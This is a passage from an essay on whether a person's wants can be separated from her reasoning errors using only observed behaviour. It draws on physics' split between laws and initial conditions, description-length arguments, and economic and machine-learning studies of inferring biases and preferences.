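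The students may not have known what keyboards cost, but a similar effect appeared in an experiment where people knew exactly what they were pricing. The researchers played them an unpleasant noise through headphones, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Those asked about 50 cents went on to demand more for listening to further noises. Everyone still sensibly asked for more money to hear a longer noise. Similarly, nearly all the students in the first experiment offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

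Later attempts to repeat these results found weaker effects, which is a reason for some caution. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on what people would pay for common goods, and none on what they would pay for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect than the original had. It seems likely that arbitrary numbers can move prices, though not usually by a factor of three.

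Even on the original results, people may have some preferences before anyone asks about them. Bernheim and Rangel use the pattern to illustrate how much their ranking can preserve. Suppose the most a student would pay for the keyboard varies from $16 to $56, depending on the number she is thinking of. She would always buy it at $10 and never at $60, so the rule ranks buying above not buying at $10 and below it at $60. At $30 her choice depends on the number, so the rule leaves the two options unranked. There may be a fact about what she wants at $10 and at $60, but none at $30.

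### A poor description or an optional one?

Theorem 1 guarantees that some compatible pair always fits Joe's behaviour, so these findings can't rule out every split. For instance, a reward function could give keyboards a higher score after the student has written down a large number. Infante and colleagues deny that Joe has a ranking that stays the same when the counter is rearranged, or that his reasoning tries to follow one, so on their view a split that credits him with such a ranking describes him badly.

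Armstrong's objection, that behaviour doesn't determine a single split, is different because it would apply even to someone whose choices were perfectly consistent. The greedy pair and its double negative would both still fit those choices. The evidence about mugs and wine bears directly on the denial but hardly on Armstrong's objection. The denial would look much less plausible if different ways of removing people's errors kept leading to the same preference, for example if informing Joe, calming him down and letting him sleep on it all made him choose fruit wherever it stood on the counter.

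The two views differ less when somebody has to decide for Joe. Infante and colleagues don't object to economists adjusting inconsistent choices to fit a model, as long as the economists don't claim to have discovered what people really want. They call this *regularisation*, and compare it to a study of unemployment that needs one home address for every worker. Some workers have two homes and others have none, so the researcher has to choose a rule, but nobody would say the rule reveals where a worker with two homes truly lives. Armstrong could describe his own choice of a split in much the same way.

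Jessica Taylor makes a more general denial in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She argues that minds tend to have components that are partly like beliefs and partly like values, rather than a separate part for each, and that these components change with intelligence without being fully determined by it. She is responding to Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This naturally suggests a mind with separate parts for its beliefs, which improve as it becomes more intelligent, and its values, which need not change.

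One of her reasons is that values depend on concepts, and learning can replace the concepts. Suppose the woman started her diet to rid her body of "toxins", then learns that the toxins she had read about don't exist. Her old want no longer has an object. She might decide that she had cared about living longer, or about feeling in control, or she might lose interest. What she wants has to change, but the discovery doesn't determine how. It is hard to say whether her belief or her value has changed.

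A change in beliefs can also be offset by a change in values in the standard model of a rational agent, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results. If we double the probability of rain and halve the value of everything that happens in the rain, with a matching adjustment for dry weather, the agent makes exactly the same choices. Kőszegi and Rabin rule this out by assuming that a dollar is worth the same whether a coin lands heads or tails, so an odd bet has to come from an odd belief. That assumption is safe for dollars but would be much less safe for cake, which may be worth more to the woman on some evenings than on others.

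Taylor's split differs slightly from the one between planner and reward function, because a planner includes habits and lapses as well as beliefs. Her argument is also philosophical and covers minds in general, including artificial ones, so it can't establish how far human beings in particular fail to divide in this way. But if she is right, SuperReasoner is an even more questionable guide to Joe's preferences than Infante and colleagues suggest, because giving Joe perfect information and unlimited intelligence would also give him new concepts, and with them new things to want. Even if he then chose the fruit every time, we wouldn't know whether we had corrected his mistakes or replaced his preferences.

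## How physics separates laws from initial conditions

For more than three centuries, physicists have explained a planet's motion by a law, which holds for every planet, and initial conditions, which have to be measured for each one. Kokotajlo compares this division to the one between a person's reward (what they want) and planner (how they pursue it), which nobody has yet made in a way that everyone accepts. Armstrong replied that the division is very natural in physics but not in people. To judge between them, we need to know what makes the physicists' division a good one.

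The physicist Eugene Wigner regarded the clear separation of laws from initial conditions as a surprising discovery of Newton's age. In his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), he contrasted Newton with Johannes Kepler, who had looked for exact rules for the sizes of the planets' orbits as well as for their motions. In 1596 Kepler thought he had found a rule for the sizes. He nested the five regular solids inside one another, with a sphere between each solid and the next and one more at each end. This gave exactly six spheres, one for each planet then known, at roughly the right distances.

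Newton's law of gravity allows orbits of any size. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and from that ratio the law gives Jupiter a year about 11.9 times as long as ours. The law does not explain the distance itself, which astronomers now attribute to how the Solar System happened to form.

Kepler was wrong about the sizes of orbits, rather than just using a different convention. His rule had no place for a seventh planet, and William Herschel found one in 1781. Astronomers have since found planets around other stars with orbits of many other sizes, all obeying the same law of gravity. Because of this evidence, the sizes of orbits now count as initial conditions rather than laws. By contrast, no forecast about the woman changes if we count her slice of cake as a lapse instead of something she wanted, and adjust the rest of the account to match.

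In a passage that Brading and Castellani (2003) reprint in *Classic texts*, Wigner calls the division between laws and initial conditions an "artifice". He says people devised it so that they could attribute the world's complications to something accidental and keep a domain where simple laws hold. He allows that it might look unnatural from a very detached point of view and that it probably has limits, but thinks it is one of the most fruitful abstractions anyone has made. His view is compatible with calling the division a discovery, because people invented it and then found that it works.

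According to Wigner, the separation works because a fairly small set of initial conditions often contains everything relevant to the events in question, and because the same conditions lead to the same result wherever and whenever they occur. Both are doubtful for the woman on the diet. Whether she takes a slice at a party may depend on years of earlier diets and parties. A policy also allows a situation to include the whole history that led to it, and in that case she never faces the same situation twice.

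### One history shows a law at work many times

A commenter under Kokotajlo's post pointed out that laws and planners differ in structure. A law takes one state of the world and returns the next, so a single history contains many examples of what it does. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, but we see only one policy and never see the reward function the planner was given.

Suppose someone throws a ball straight up at 10 metres per second, and a camera records its height and upward speed every fifth of a second. If we round the acceleration of gravity to 10 and ignore the air, the readings are:

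| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 |

The speed falls by 2 from each reading to the next, and the height changes by a fifth of the average of the two speeds. All nine steps between the ten readings follow this rule. Someone could guess it from the first three readings and check it against the remaining seven steps.

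The readings also rule out a law that ignores the current state, which is the counterpart of the indifferent planner. Such a law would return the same next state every time, so the ball would reach its second position and stay there. Kokotajlo's degenerate law, which lists every event, avoids this problem because it produces the whole of history at once and need not apply the same rule at every step.

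That requirement is Wigner's second circumstance, and it is also an assumption. Without it, a rule could specify a position for each time ("at the fourth reading, be at 4.2 metres") and so fit any ten readings. But physicists can test the assumption by throwing the ball again on another day, and it has passed a great many such tests.

The difference is clear in a world with eight possible states. A law is a table with eight rows, which gives the next state for each current state. There are 8^8 such tables, as many as there were planners in the world of bakery, party and home. Each new step we observe fills in one row, so a history that passes through all eight states and returns to where it began leaves one law. But the woman's complete policy fills in only one row of her planner's table, and we can't tell from the policy which row it is. About two million planners remain for each reward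 function.

Watching her choose whether to eat cake at many meals doesn't let us work out her planner. We could describe the planner as a rule that she applies at every meal, which takes how much she wants each option, her tiredness and the company, and returns a choice. Each meal would then be an example of the rule, so we would see her planner at work more than once. But a record of her meals contains only her choices, not how much she wanted the cake each time, whereas the camera records both the state that goes into each step and the state that comes out. It is like trying to work out an exchange rate from a thousand receipts that give only the amount in dollars. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing someone in more environments can't resolve this ambiguity.

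So the most important difference is whether we can see the inputs, and physicists can often choose them as well. They can throw the ball at 5 metres per second, then at 15, and see that the same rule holds. Another commenter argued that physicists therefore don't have to rely on Occam's razor alone to separate laws from initial conditions, because every experiment answers a what-if question. The reply was that an experiment shows only what actually happens, not what would have happened under other conditions.

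The reply is correct, but the commenter's point mostly stands. Someone who throws a second ball at 15 metres per second hasn't seen what the first ball would have done at that speed. She infers it by assuming that one law governs both throws, which is the assumption she has been testing. To test a planner the same way, someone would have to give a person different goals and see what stayed the same.

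### Where physicists also have to choose

Other parts of the division in physics are less firm. Any of the ten readings could serve as the initial condition, because the rule can be run backwards as well as forwards. A physicist can also use the principle of least action to calculate the ball's path from its heights at the first and last readings, without knowing its starting speed. And some laws restrict the starting state itself. One of Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism ties the electric field at each moment to the charges present at that moment, so a physicist can't choose the two independently when setting the initial conditions.

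What counts as a law is also disputed. *Natural Laws Are Descriptions, not Rules*, an online essay, connects the idea that laws are rules with Descartes and Newton, who could think of God as laying them down, and raises the question of whether the idea makes sense without a lawgiver. A common alternative is the *best-system account*, which David Lewis developed from ideas of John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey. Truths about the world can be organised into many different systems, some simple but leaving out a lot, others informative but long. On this account, the laws are the regularities in the system that best balances simplicity and informativeness.

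Simplicity depends on language here too. In the 1983 paper that discusses the man born on a Tuesday, Lewis noticed that for any system, however complicated, someone could invent a word F that applies to all things in worlds where the system is true and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" would be a perfectly simple system with all the information of the original. Lewis therefore allowed only words for natural properties, much as he presumed that people want the more natural of the things they might want. In both cases, someone needs a view about what is natural before they can use simplicity to choose among the candidates.

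In practice this is less of a problem for physicists than for someone observing the woman. Compared with a law that gets wrong how things fall, the right rule shortens the description of the data more with every reading, so a change of language that adds a fixed number of bits soon stops mattering. But the saving stays small, however much physicists observe, when the alternative is a law that implicitly contains the right rule, such as Kokotajlo's list of events in its most compressed form. To rule out such a law, they need to require that the same rule apply at every step, or something similar.

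Some physicists and philosophers would also count one initial condition, the state in which the universe began, as a law. *Entropy* measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a thing's large-scale description. Far more arrangements of an egg's molecules make a mess than make a whole egg, so the mess has higher entropy. The laws of motion allow the mess to become an egg again, but we never see this happen. The usual explanation is that the universe began with extremely low entropy. *Time and Chance*, by the philosopher David Albert (2000), treats that beginning as a law. He has a good case by the best-system standard, because one short statement about the beginning adds a great deal of information about everything since.

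In 1983 James Hartle and Stephen Hawking went further with their *no-boundary proposal*, which says roughly that the universe has no initial edge, just as the Earth's surface has no edge at the South Pole. If this is right, a general principle fixes the quantum state of the universe, and physicists don't need to specify a separate starting state. The proposal remains controversial. If it succeeded, something that had looked accidental would turn out to be lawful, the reverse of what happened to Kepler.

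So the division in physics is partly conventional, which gives some support to Kokotajlo's parallel. However, the choice matters less in physics than in the woman's case. Two people can agree about how the universe began and everything that followed, even if one counts its low-entropy beginning as a law and the other counts it as an initial condition. They may treat a few what-if questions differently, since the first holds the beginning fixed and the second is willing to vary it. But two friends who disagree about whether the woman wants the cake will do opposite things when they visit her.

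Roberto Mangabeira Unger and Lee Smolin (2015), in *The Singular Universe and the Reality of Time*, object to separating laws from initial conditions for the universe as a whole. The separation suits a small part of the universe, which experimenters can prepare repeatedly in different starting states while the law stays the same. The whole universe happens only once, so Unger and Smolin think the distinction loses the meaning it has in a laboratory.

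This affects both sides of the dispute about people. Kokotajlo's parallel is with the complete history of the world, where Unger and Smolin think the division fails, whereas Armstrong's confidence that physics divides naturally seems to come from theories that physicists have tested on parts of the world. If Unger and Smolin are right, the universe resembles the woman more closely than Armstrong allows, because there is only one of each. I suspect most physicists would reply that the universe contains many falling balls and orbiting planets, and that they have tested on these the same laws they apply to the whole. On that view, only the starting state of the universe has no second case to compare it with. A complete record of the woman's choices also has many parts, but it doesn't include the input to any of them.

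### Answering what-if questions

Wigner said that if we knew every event everywhere and at all times, "there would be no use for the laws of physics" (quoted in Today in Science History). He thought the laws might still give us pleasure, but no new information.

Kokotajlo disagrees, because physicists who knew every event would still need to separate laws from initial conditions to answer what-if questions, such as his question about the nuclear launch codes. A complete list of events would include the fact that nobody posted the codes on the internet, but not what would have happened if someone had. Kokotajlo seems to be right on this point and Wigner wrong, unless "every event" also covers hypothetical events.

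A commenter replied that a good enough predicting program could answer the question without any such division. You would give the program everything observed so far, add a video of someone posting the codes, and have it predict what comes next. For a question about last year, you would end the record last year and add the video there.

This works only if the program can handle a record that differs from the actual one. A program that has merely memorised history can't do that, so a useful one must take in a state of affairs and work out what follows, as a law does. Another commenter made a similar point, that predicting and answering what-if questions are almost the same activity. Both involve feeding conditions into the laws, except that what-if questions use conditions that aren't actual.

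Adding a video also changes the question slightly. A program given a falling barometer reading will rightly predict a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, a video of the launch codes online is evidence about other things, for example that the codes were fake or that a government was already collapsing. To find out what the posting itself would have caused, we have to change only the posting and keep the rest as it was. So the program can hide the division, but it doesn't really remove it.

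But this success doesn't carry over to the woman as neatly as Kokotajlo suggests. Her policy already includes what she would have done if her host had served fruit, or if she had slept well, so an observer can look these up without deciding what she wants. In this respect a policy is more like a law than like the history of the world, since each takes a situation and returns what happens in it. Knowing her policy is like knowing what follows from every possible physical state. A physicist who knew that, and had also measured the actual state, would already have separated the laws from the initial conditions.

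Armstrong comes close to saying this when he compares physicists' predictions to working out a policy. The woman's policy leaves open what she would do if she wanted something else. This weakens the parallel, but not Kokotajlo's criticism of the reasons given for Conjecture 9.

### Regularities on one side, accidents on the other

We could try to define a good division formally, then check whether the definition picks out the intended pair. One idea comes from Wigner's description, in which the laws contain the regularities and the initial conditions contain the accidents. A *two-part code* makes this precise. It describes data by first stating a model, which allows a range of possible data, and then saying which possibility occurred. We choose the description with the shortest total length, and if there is a tie, the one with the shortest model, so that nothing accidental gets into the model.

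Take the ball again. Suppose each of the twenty numbers in its table takes 10 bits to write down, and the rule for falling takes 60. (These figures are only for illustration.)

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ten readings are possible | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| The ball obeys the rule for falling | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| The ball makes exactly this throw | 80 | 0 | 80 |

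The last two rows have the same total, so we choose the one with the shorter model, which is the rule for falling. The remaining 20 bits encode the height and speed at the first reading. The code therefore separates the law from the initial condition, as a physicist would. With a hundred readings instead of ten, the first total would rise to 2,000 bits and the other two would hardly change.

We can now treat the planner as the model and the reward function as the rest. In the world of three situations, it takes three bits to specify which of the eight policies the woman has. The greedy planner allows all eight, so the reward function has to supply the three bits. The indifferent planner allows only her actual policy, so it contains the three bits itself. If we ignore the few bits needed to describe either kind of planner, both options take three bits in total, and we choose the greedy one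 if we prefer a shorter model. The same preference that kept the speed of the throw out of the law of falling therefore leads us to treat all her lapses as things she wanted.

That world is too small to contain much regularity, so consider her diary of a thousand evenings. "She leaves the cake unless she is tired", followed by a list of exceptions, might be much shorter than the diary, which would make it a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But this code separates what is regular about her from what is irregular, which is different from separating her wants from her mistakes. Giving in when she is tired is regular, so it goes into the model with her wish to be healthy. Psychologists can study biases because people repeat their mistakes in this way. If she was wide awake one evening and ate the cake because it was her daughter's birthday, that goes on the list of exceptions, though it was probably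 not a mistake.

### Whether the halves are independent

Another idea is that the two halves of a good division should have nothing to do with each other. The person who throws a ball doesn't consult the law of gravity to decide how hard to throw it. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, turn this into a principle by defining how much information two objects share:

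I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

The algorithmic mutual information I(x : y) is the number of bits we save by compressing x and y together instead of separately. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2016) postulate that if a starting state s is prepared without any knowledge of the mechanism M that will act on it, then I(s : M) is zero, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on how long the descriptions are.

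They show that a version of the second law of thermodynamics follows. Suppose the law D is one-to-one, so that different states always lead to different states. By the postulate, knowing the law doesn't help to describe the starting state s. But anyone who knows the law can compute s from the later state D(s), and D(s) from s, so given the law both need equally long descriptions. Without the law, the description of D(s) can only be longer or stay the same. Writing D* for the shortest program for the law, and leaving out constants,

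K(s) = K(s | D*) = K(D(s) | D*) ≤ K(D(s)).

So the later state is never simpler than the starting state. One of their illustrations is a gas in a box of 100 by 100 small cells, with particles filling every cell in one half. Describing this takes little more than the lengths of two sides, or about twelve bits. Once the particles have spread out, describing which cells are full may take nearly 10,000 bits. For the reverse to happen, the spread-out particles would have to start in an arrangement tuned to the law, so that the law brought them all back into one half. The arrangement and the law would then share a lot of information, which the postulate rules out.

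This gives physicists a reason to treat the earlier state as the initial one, which the ball's reversible rule did not. Janzing and colleagues make the same point with particles that bounce off an uneven wall. The particles' positions contain information about the wall's shape only after they bounce. They acknowledge that complexity depends on the choice of computer, which could arguably make it unsuitable for physics, and suggest that someone may one day define a more physical version based on realistic interactions between particles.

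Testing whether a pair's two halves are independent doesn't single out the intended pair, because degenerate pairs pass the test. Two objects can't share more information than the simpler of them contains, so a pair passes whenever one half is very simple. The indifferent planner with zero reward passes because the zero reward takes only a few bits to describe. The greedy pair and its double negative pass because their planners are very simple, and both of Kokotajlo's degenerate accounts of the world pass because one half is empty or idle. The test also can't distinguish a pair from its negative, since putting a minus sign on each half changes the description lengths by a few bits at most.

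The intended pair may do worse because a person's wants and her ways of reasoning come from the same genes and upbringing, and they also influence each other. After ten failed diets, the woman might stop wanting to be thin because she knows how weak-willed she is. Her wants would then carry information about her planner. The postulate covers only starting states prepared without knowledge of the mechanism, so it gives no reason to expect independence here. An observer who insisted on independence anyway would have to prefer the account in which she wants nothing.

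Requiring both halves to be substantial as well as independent still doesn't ensure that the reward function describes what the woman wants. We can cut the shortest program for her policy in the middle, store the first half in the planner, and write the second half into the digits of the scores that make up the reward function. These scores make no sense as an account of what she wants, but the planner can read their digits, join the two halves, run the program and return her policy. The pair is therefore compatible, and it is about as short as any pair can be. Its halves are equally long and share almost no information, because if they shared much, the program could have been shorter.

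The same trick would produce a sham law of nature and a sham initial condition. It fails for the ball because the camera has already recorded the height and speed that make up the initial condition, which leaves no room there for half a program. But nobody has recorded the woman's reward function, so it can contain anything the planner needs.

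## Whether tests and testimony can separate planner from reward

A physicist can test a rule by throwing a second ball at a speed she has chosen. Someone observing the woman on the diet could likewise offer her carefully chosen options, pay her to pursue a goal he has picked, or ask her what she wants. Economists and machine-learning researchers have tried versions of all three, and they often manage to separate how a person decides from what the person wants. But they always begin by assuming part of the planner, so we need to know how much they assume and whether anyone can check it.

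### Two questions about money

Suppose the woman is indifferent between $10 now and $15 tomorrow. Economists describe such choices with a utility function u, which gives the value she places on a sum of money, and a *discount factor* δ, which multiplies the value of anything she has to wait a day for. Her indifference means that

u(10) = δu(15).

This is one equation with two unknowns. If every dollar is worth the same to her, u(15) is 1.5 times u(10), so δ is 2/3 and she is very impatient. If value grows with the square root of the sum, δ is about 0.82. If she has no use for more than $10, the two sums are worth the same to her, so δ is 1 and she is perfectly patient.

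More questions of this kind don't help, because if u and δ fit all her choices between a sum now and a larger sum later, then so do u² and δ², or any other positive power of both.

Suppose she is also indifferent between $10 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $15, both paid today. In *expected utility*, the standard model that weights each value by its probability, u(10) = 0.9u(15) if getting nothing is worth zero. So u(10)/u(15) is 0.9, and by the first equation δ is also 0.9.

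The second question gave us the answer only because we assumed that she weighs a 90 per cent chance at exactly 0.9. That is an assumption about her planner, and people who make the usual choices in the Allais paradox seem to violate it. We also assumed that she trusts the promise of money tomorrow. Other assumptions turn the same two answers into different discount factors:

| How she decides | u(10)/u(15) | δ |
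|---|---|---|
| She weighs chances correctly and trusts the promise | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| She treats a 90% chance as if it were 73%, and trusts the promise | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| She weighs chances correctly, but thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will pay her tomorrow | 0.9 | 1 |

An observer can partly check the assumption that a person weighs chances correctly. If she does, she should also be indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a 45 per cent chance of $15. If she isn't, expected utility doesn't describe her. If she is, she may still be misjudging chances in a regular way, since someone who cubes every probability, so that 0.9 counts as about 0.73, would also pass this test. An observer who assumes she does this can still fit all her answers by cubing her utilities and discount factor too.

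### Patience in records of everyday choices

Economists often have only a record of what people bought and when. John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that such a record does not reveal how patient people are (their discount factor). Abbring and Daljord (2018) restate the result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Once the economist has fixed the value of one reference option, then for any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, exactly one utility function reproduces all of the choices. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, or assume a convenient form for the utility function.

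Another approach is to find something that changes what people can expect later without changing what they get now. Economists call the assumption that current payoffs stay the same an *exclusion restriction*. For example, a textbook's resale price presumably doesn't affect how useful the book is this term. If students buy more copies when they expect a good resale price, they must care about the future, and the size of the response is evidence of how much.

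Abbring and Daljord show that, if we leave out values very close to 1, one exclusion restriction leaves only finitely many possible discount factors, but possibly more than one. Suppose some news makes buying worth one unit more next month and one unit less the month after, and changes nothing today. The news then changes the appeal of buying by δ − δ², where δ is the monthly discount factor. If the observed change is 0.21, δ could be 0.3 or 0.7. A second piece of news with a different pattern would usually decide between them. If the observed change were 0.3, no discount factor would fit, because δ − δ² is never more than 0.25, and the economist would know that some assumption was wrong.

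This is an advantage over the model without exclusion restrictions, which no record of choices could contradict. But the restriction can be false. For example, a student who plans to sell a book may avoid writing in it, and so get less use from it now. The method also assumes that people maximise expected utility with correct expectations, and that the random shocks to their choices follow a known distribution. Abbring and Daljord note that with almost no restriction on the shocks, every discount factor becomes possible again.

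The woman on the diet may be tempted, which is different from being impatient. Economists represent temptation with a second number, β, which multiplies the value of everything after today. She gives weight 1 to today, βδ to tomorrow and βδ² to the day after. If β is less than 1, she will plan to skip tomorrow's cake and then eat it when tomorrow comes. If β is 1 and δ is low, she cares little about the future but keeps to her plans.

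Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025, dating from 2020) that any values of β and δ fit a record of choices, given a suitable utility function. Two exclusion restrictions usually reduce the possibilities to a finite number. But in their simulations, the product βδ was easy to estimate precisely while β and δ separately were not, because someone weighing today against tomorrow uses only the product. She gives tomorrow a weight of 0.63 whether β is 0.7 and δ is 0.9 or the reverse.

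They suggest looking for preference reversals instead. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Looking for people who willingly restrict their later choices, like the smokers who deposited money, could also help. Their own analysis assumes that people correctly foresee how they will be tempted, but many dieters don't.

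Even a precise estimate of β would show only that the woman's choices change as the cake gets closer, not whether to call β a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel found arguments both for the view that the choice she makes when the cake is far off expresses what she wants and for the view that the choice she makes when it is near does.

The milder ambiguity in Kang's lecture note, over a term that depends only on the situation, remains even when the economist knows the discount factor and how each action changes the situation. Suppose we add 5 to the reward of everything the woman does in the bakery, and subtract 5, discounted by one step, from any action that takes her there. The two changes cancel on each visit, so they favour none of her plans over the others. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she enjoys being in the bakery or merely gets something out of having been there.

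### Choosing from a list of biases

An observer can write down a family of planners and ask which combination of planner and wants best explains the behaviour, instead of estimating one or two numbers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for imaginary people walking to lunch. One walker sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Another reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

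Their planners divide the value of a meal that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how strongly the walker discounts the future. This makes a nearby doughnut unusually tempting. Sophisticated planners foresee the temptation, but naive ones don't. The planners may also have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and they choose with some randomness. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities over a limited range of values for each feature and updates them all together.

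Its conclusions about the first walker are sensible. Either he chooses very randomly, or he is naive and prefers the café to the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them up close. Another walker eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café.

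They compared these inferences with people's. The 120 participants who had already seen evidence that a walker liked the café rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of his route. Another 71, who had not seen that evidence, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference for one shop. Of the 50 people who saw the walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 27 (54 per cent) thought he preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but guessing could easily have produced the same result.

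The comparison tests whether the algorithm shares people's assumptions, but it can't show that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for later work. They also exclude the troublesome planners from the start, namely those that ignore the reward or pursue its opposite. That restriction is reasonable, and much of the separation between the walker's wants and his weaknesses comes from it.

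### Giving someone a known goal

If the observer could choose the woman's goal, he would see an input to her planner as well as an output. In the world of bakery, party and home, her planner is a table with eight rows, one for each reward function. A complete record of her behaviour alone left each one with a probability of 1/8.

Suppose the observer now gives her three of the eight goals in turn, which fills in three rows of the table. With the first goal, she leaves the cake at the bakery and eats it at the party and at home, as she does when left to herself. With the other two she does something else, so he can rule those out as her own. Each of the five untested goals is compatible with 8^4 ways of completing the table, because its own row has to contain her policy. The first goal is compatible with all 8^5 ways, since its row is already right. The probability that the first goal is her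 own therefore rises from 1/8 to 8/(8 + 5), or 8/13. He could not have got this evidence by watching her without assigning goals, however long he watched.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the idea on simulated walkers in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The twelve kinds of walker were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, plus a noisier version of each. A neural network had to learn how the walkers planned from 8,000 examples.

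In one method, the network was told the rewards in 7,000 of the examples and used them to learn the planner. It then worked out the unknown rewards in the remaining 1,000. In a second method it knew no rewards, but it started out imitating an optimal planner and then adjusted its planner and its guesses about the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by letting an optimal planner act on the inferred rewards, and measuring how much of the available true reward it collected:

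| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known goals | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner and adjust | 86.4% |
| Assume that walkers are rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Assume that walkers are optimal | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from no starting point | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Theorem 1. Without a near-rational starting point, the network learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour better. For the optimal walker, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of moves after the walls had changed, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Its reward score was 2.6 per cent for all twelve kinds of walker, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which kind it had observed. The learned planner seems to have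 accounted for nearly all of the walkers' behaviour, much as the indifferent planner does.

Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact model of planning, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward for the optimal walker, up from 86.9 per cent with the network that had learned from known goals. They concluded that a practical method would need something between a fixed model of human bias and a completely flexible one. Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an earlier version of this work, call it a promising first try.

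A simulated walker has exactly the goal its programmer gives it, but an observer can't set a person's goals this way. If he pays the woman a dollar each time she leaves the cake, the payment is added to her reward function without replacing her own feelings about cake, so he knows only one part of the input. To use her response, he has to assume she wants the dollar.

He also has to assume that she plans the same way when she pursues her own goals. Shah and colleagues think this is reasonable for variations of the same task, but they call it a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. An observer can test part of it by learning a planner from some assigned goals and checking whether it predicts what people do when assigned others. But he can't test it on the woman's own goal without already knowing what that goal is.

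### Interfering with what someone experiences

More recent work mostly adds possible biases or changes the kind of evidence. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models a person as forming a simplified picture of a scene and then planning within it, and infers what the person tends to leave out. It suggests that with enough data and an accurate model, researchers can in principle estimate the parameters of any random process. This is too optimistic when two sets of parameters produce identical behaviour, as they did in the questions about money. The method also solves only for the biases, so information about the person's goal has to come from elsewhere.

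*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) jointly estimates the preferences and decision-making failings of language models that play a game over several rounds. The failings include a tendency to repeat earlier moves, occasional lapses, and looking only one step ahead. Because the estimation is joint, uncertainty about a model's failings carries over into uncertainty about its preferences, which avoids false precision. But the method assumes a particular planning procedure and a rule for turning plans into choices, so the uncertainty covers only the failings it models.

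Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an observer who sees only someone's choices can tell whether she is biased. Suppose a customer chooses each evening between two restaurants, one where dinner is good on 80 per cent of nights and one where it is good on 60. She fails to notice half of the good dinners, so the restaurants seem good to her on 40 and 30 per cent of nights. She will choose as an unbiased customer would if those were the true figures. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both customers start with the same beliefs and use the same decision rule, the observer's odds on which one he is watching never change, however long he watches.

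This ignorance is less serious than the kind in Theorem 1, because he could end it by eating at the restaurants himself, whereas the observer in Theorem 1 already knows everything about the woman's surroundings.

Biechy and colleagues have a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, which they model as a tendency to overlook disappointments more often the surer one is of being right. A customer with this bias may stay with the worse restaurant for ever. Their observer can detect the bias by making the dinners at her favourite restaurant bad for many nights in a row. An unbiased customer learns from this and goes elsewhere, while the biased one keeps coming back. If she was confident enough at the start, her next free choice after enough bad dinners reveals the bias with as small a chance of error as the observer likes.

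The same test fails for the customer who overlooks half of the good dinners, as long as she never mistakes a bad dinner for a good one, because a run of bad dinners looks the same to her as to anyone else. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

Biechy and colleagues conclude that AI systems need to intervene in this way to tell informed preferences from biases. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, because the model assumes that the customer wants good dinners and specifies how she chooses between restaurants. A real customer who returns after ten bad dinners may be ignoring the evidence, or she may like the waiter. The intervention can distinguish a particular bias from no bias, but not from a want that the model leaves out.

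### Asking her

A commenter under Kokotajlo's post argued that Armstrong and Mindermann leave out what people say about their own wants. For example, people say they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational, and if asked, they would say that their "reward function is not empty". Requiring a planner-reward pair to agree with such statements rules out the pair in which the woman wants nothing. The commenter didn't expect this to work for a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but thought it could work even for aliens, given what we know about how creatures in our universe evolve.

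Armstrong replied that making a statement is a form of behaviour. The woman's policy already includes everything she would say, so the indifferent planner produces her denial that she wants nothing along with the rest of her behaviour. Anyone who uses the denial as evidence of what she wants has to assume that she is telling the truth and that they have understood her.

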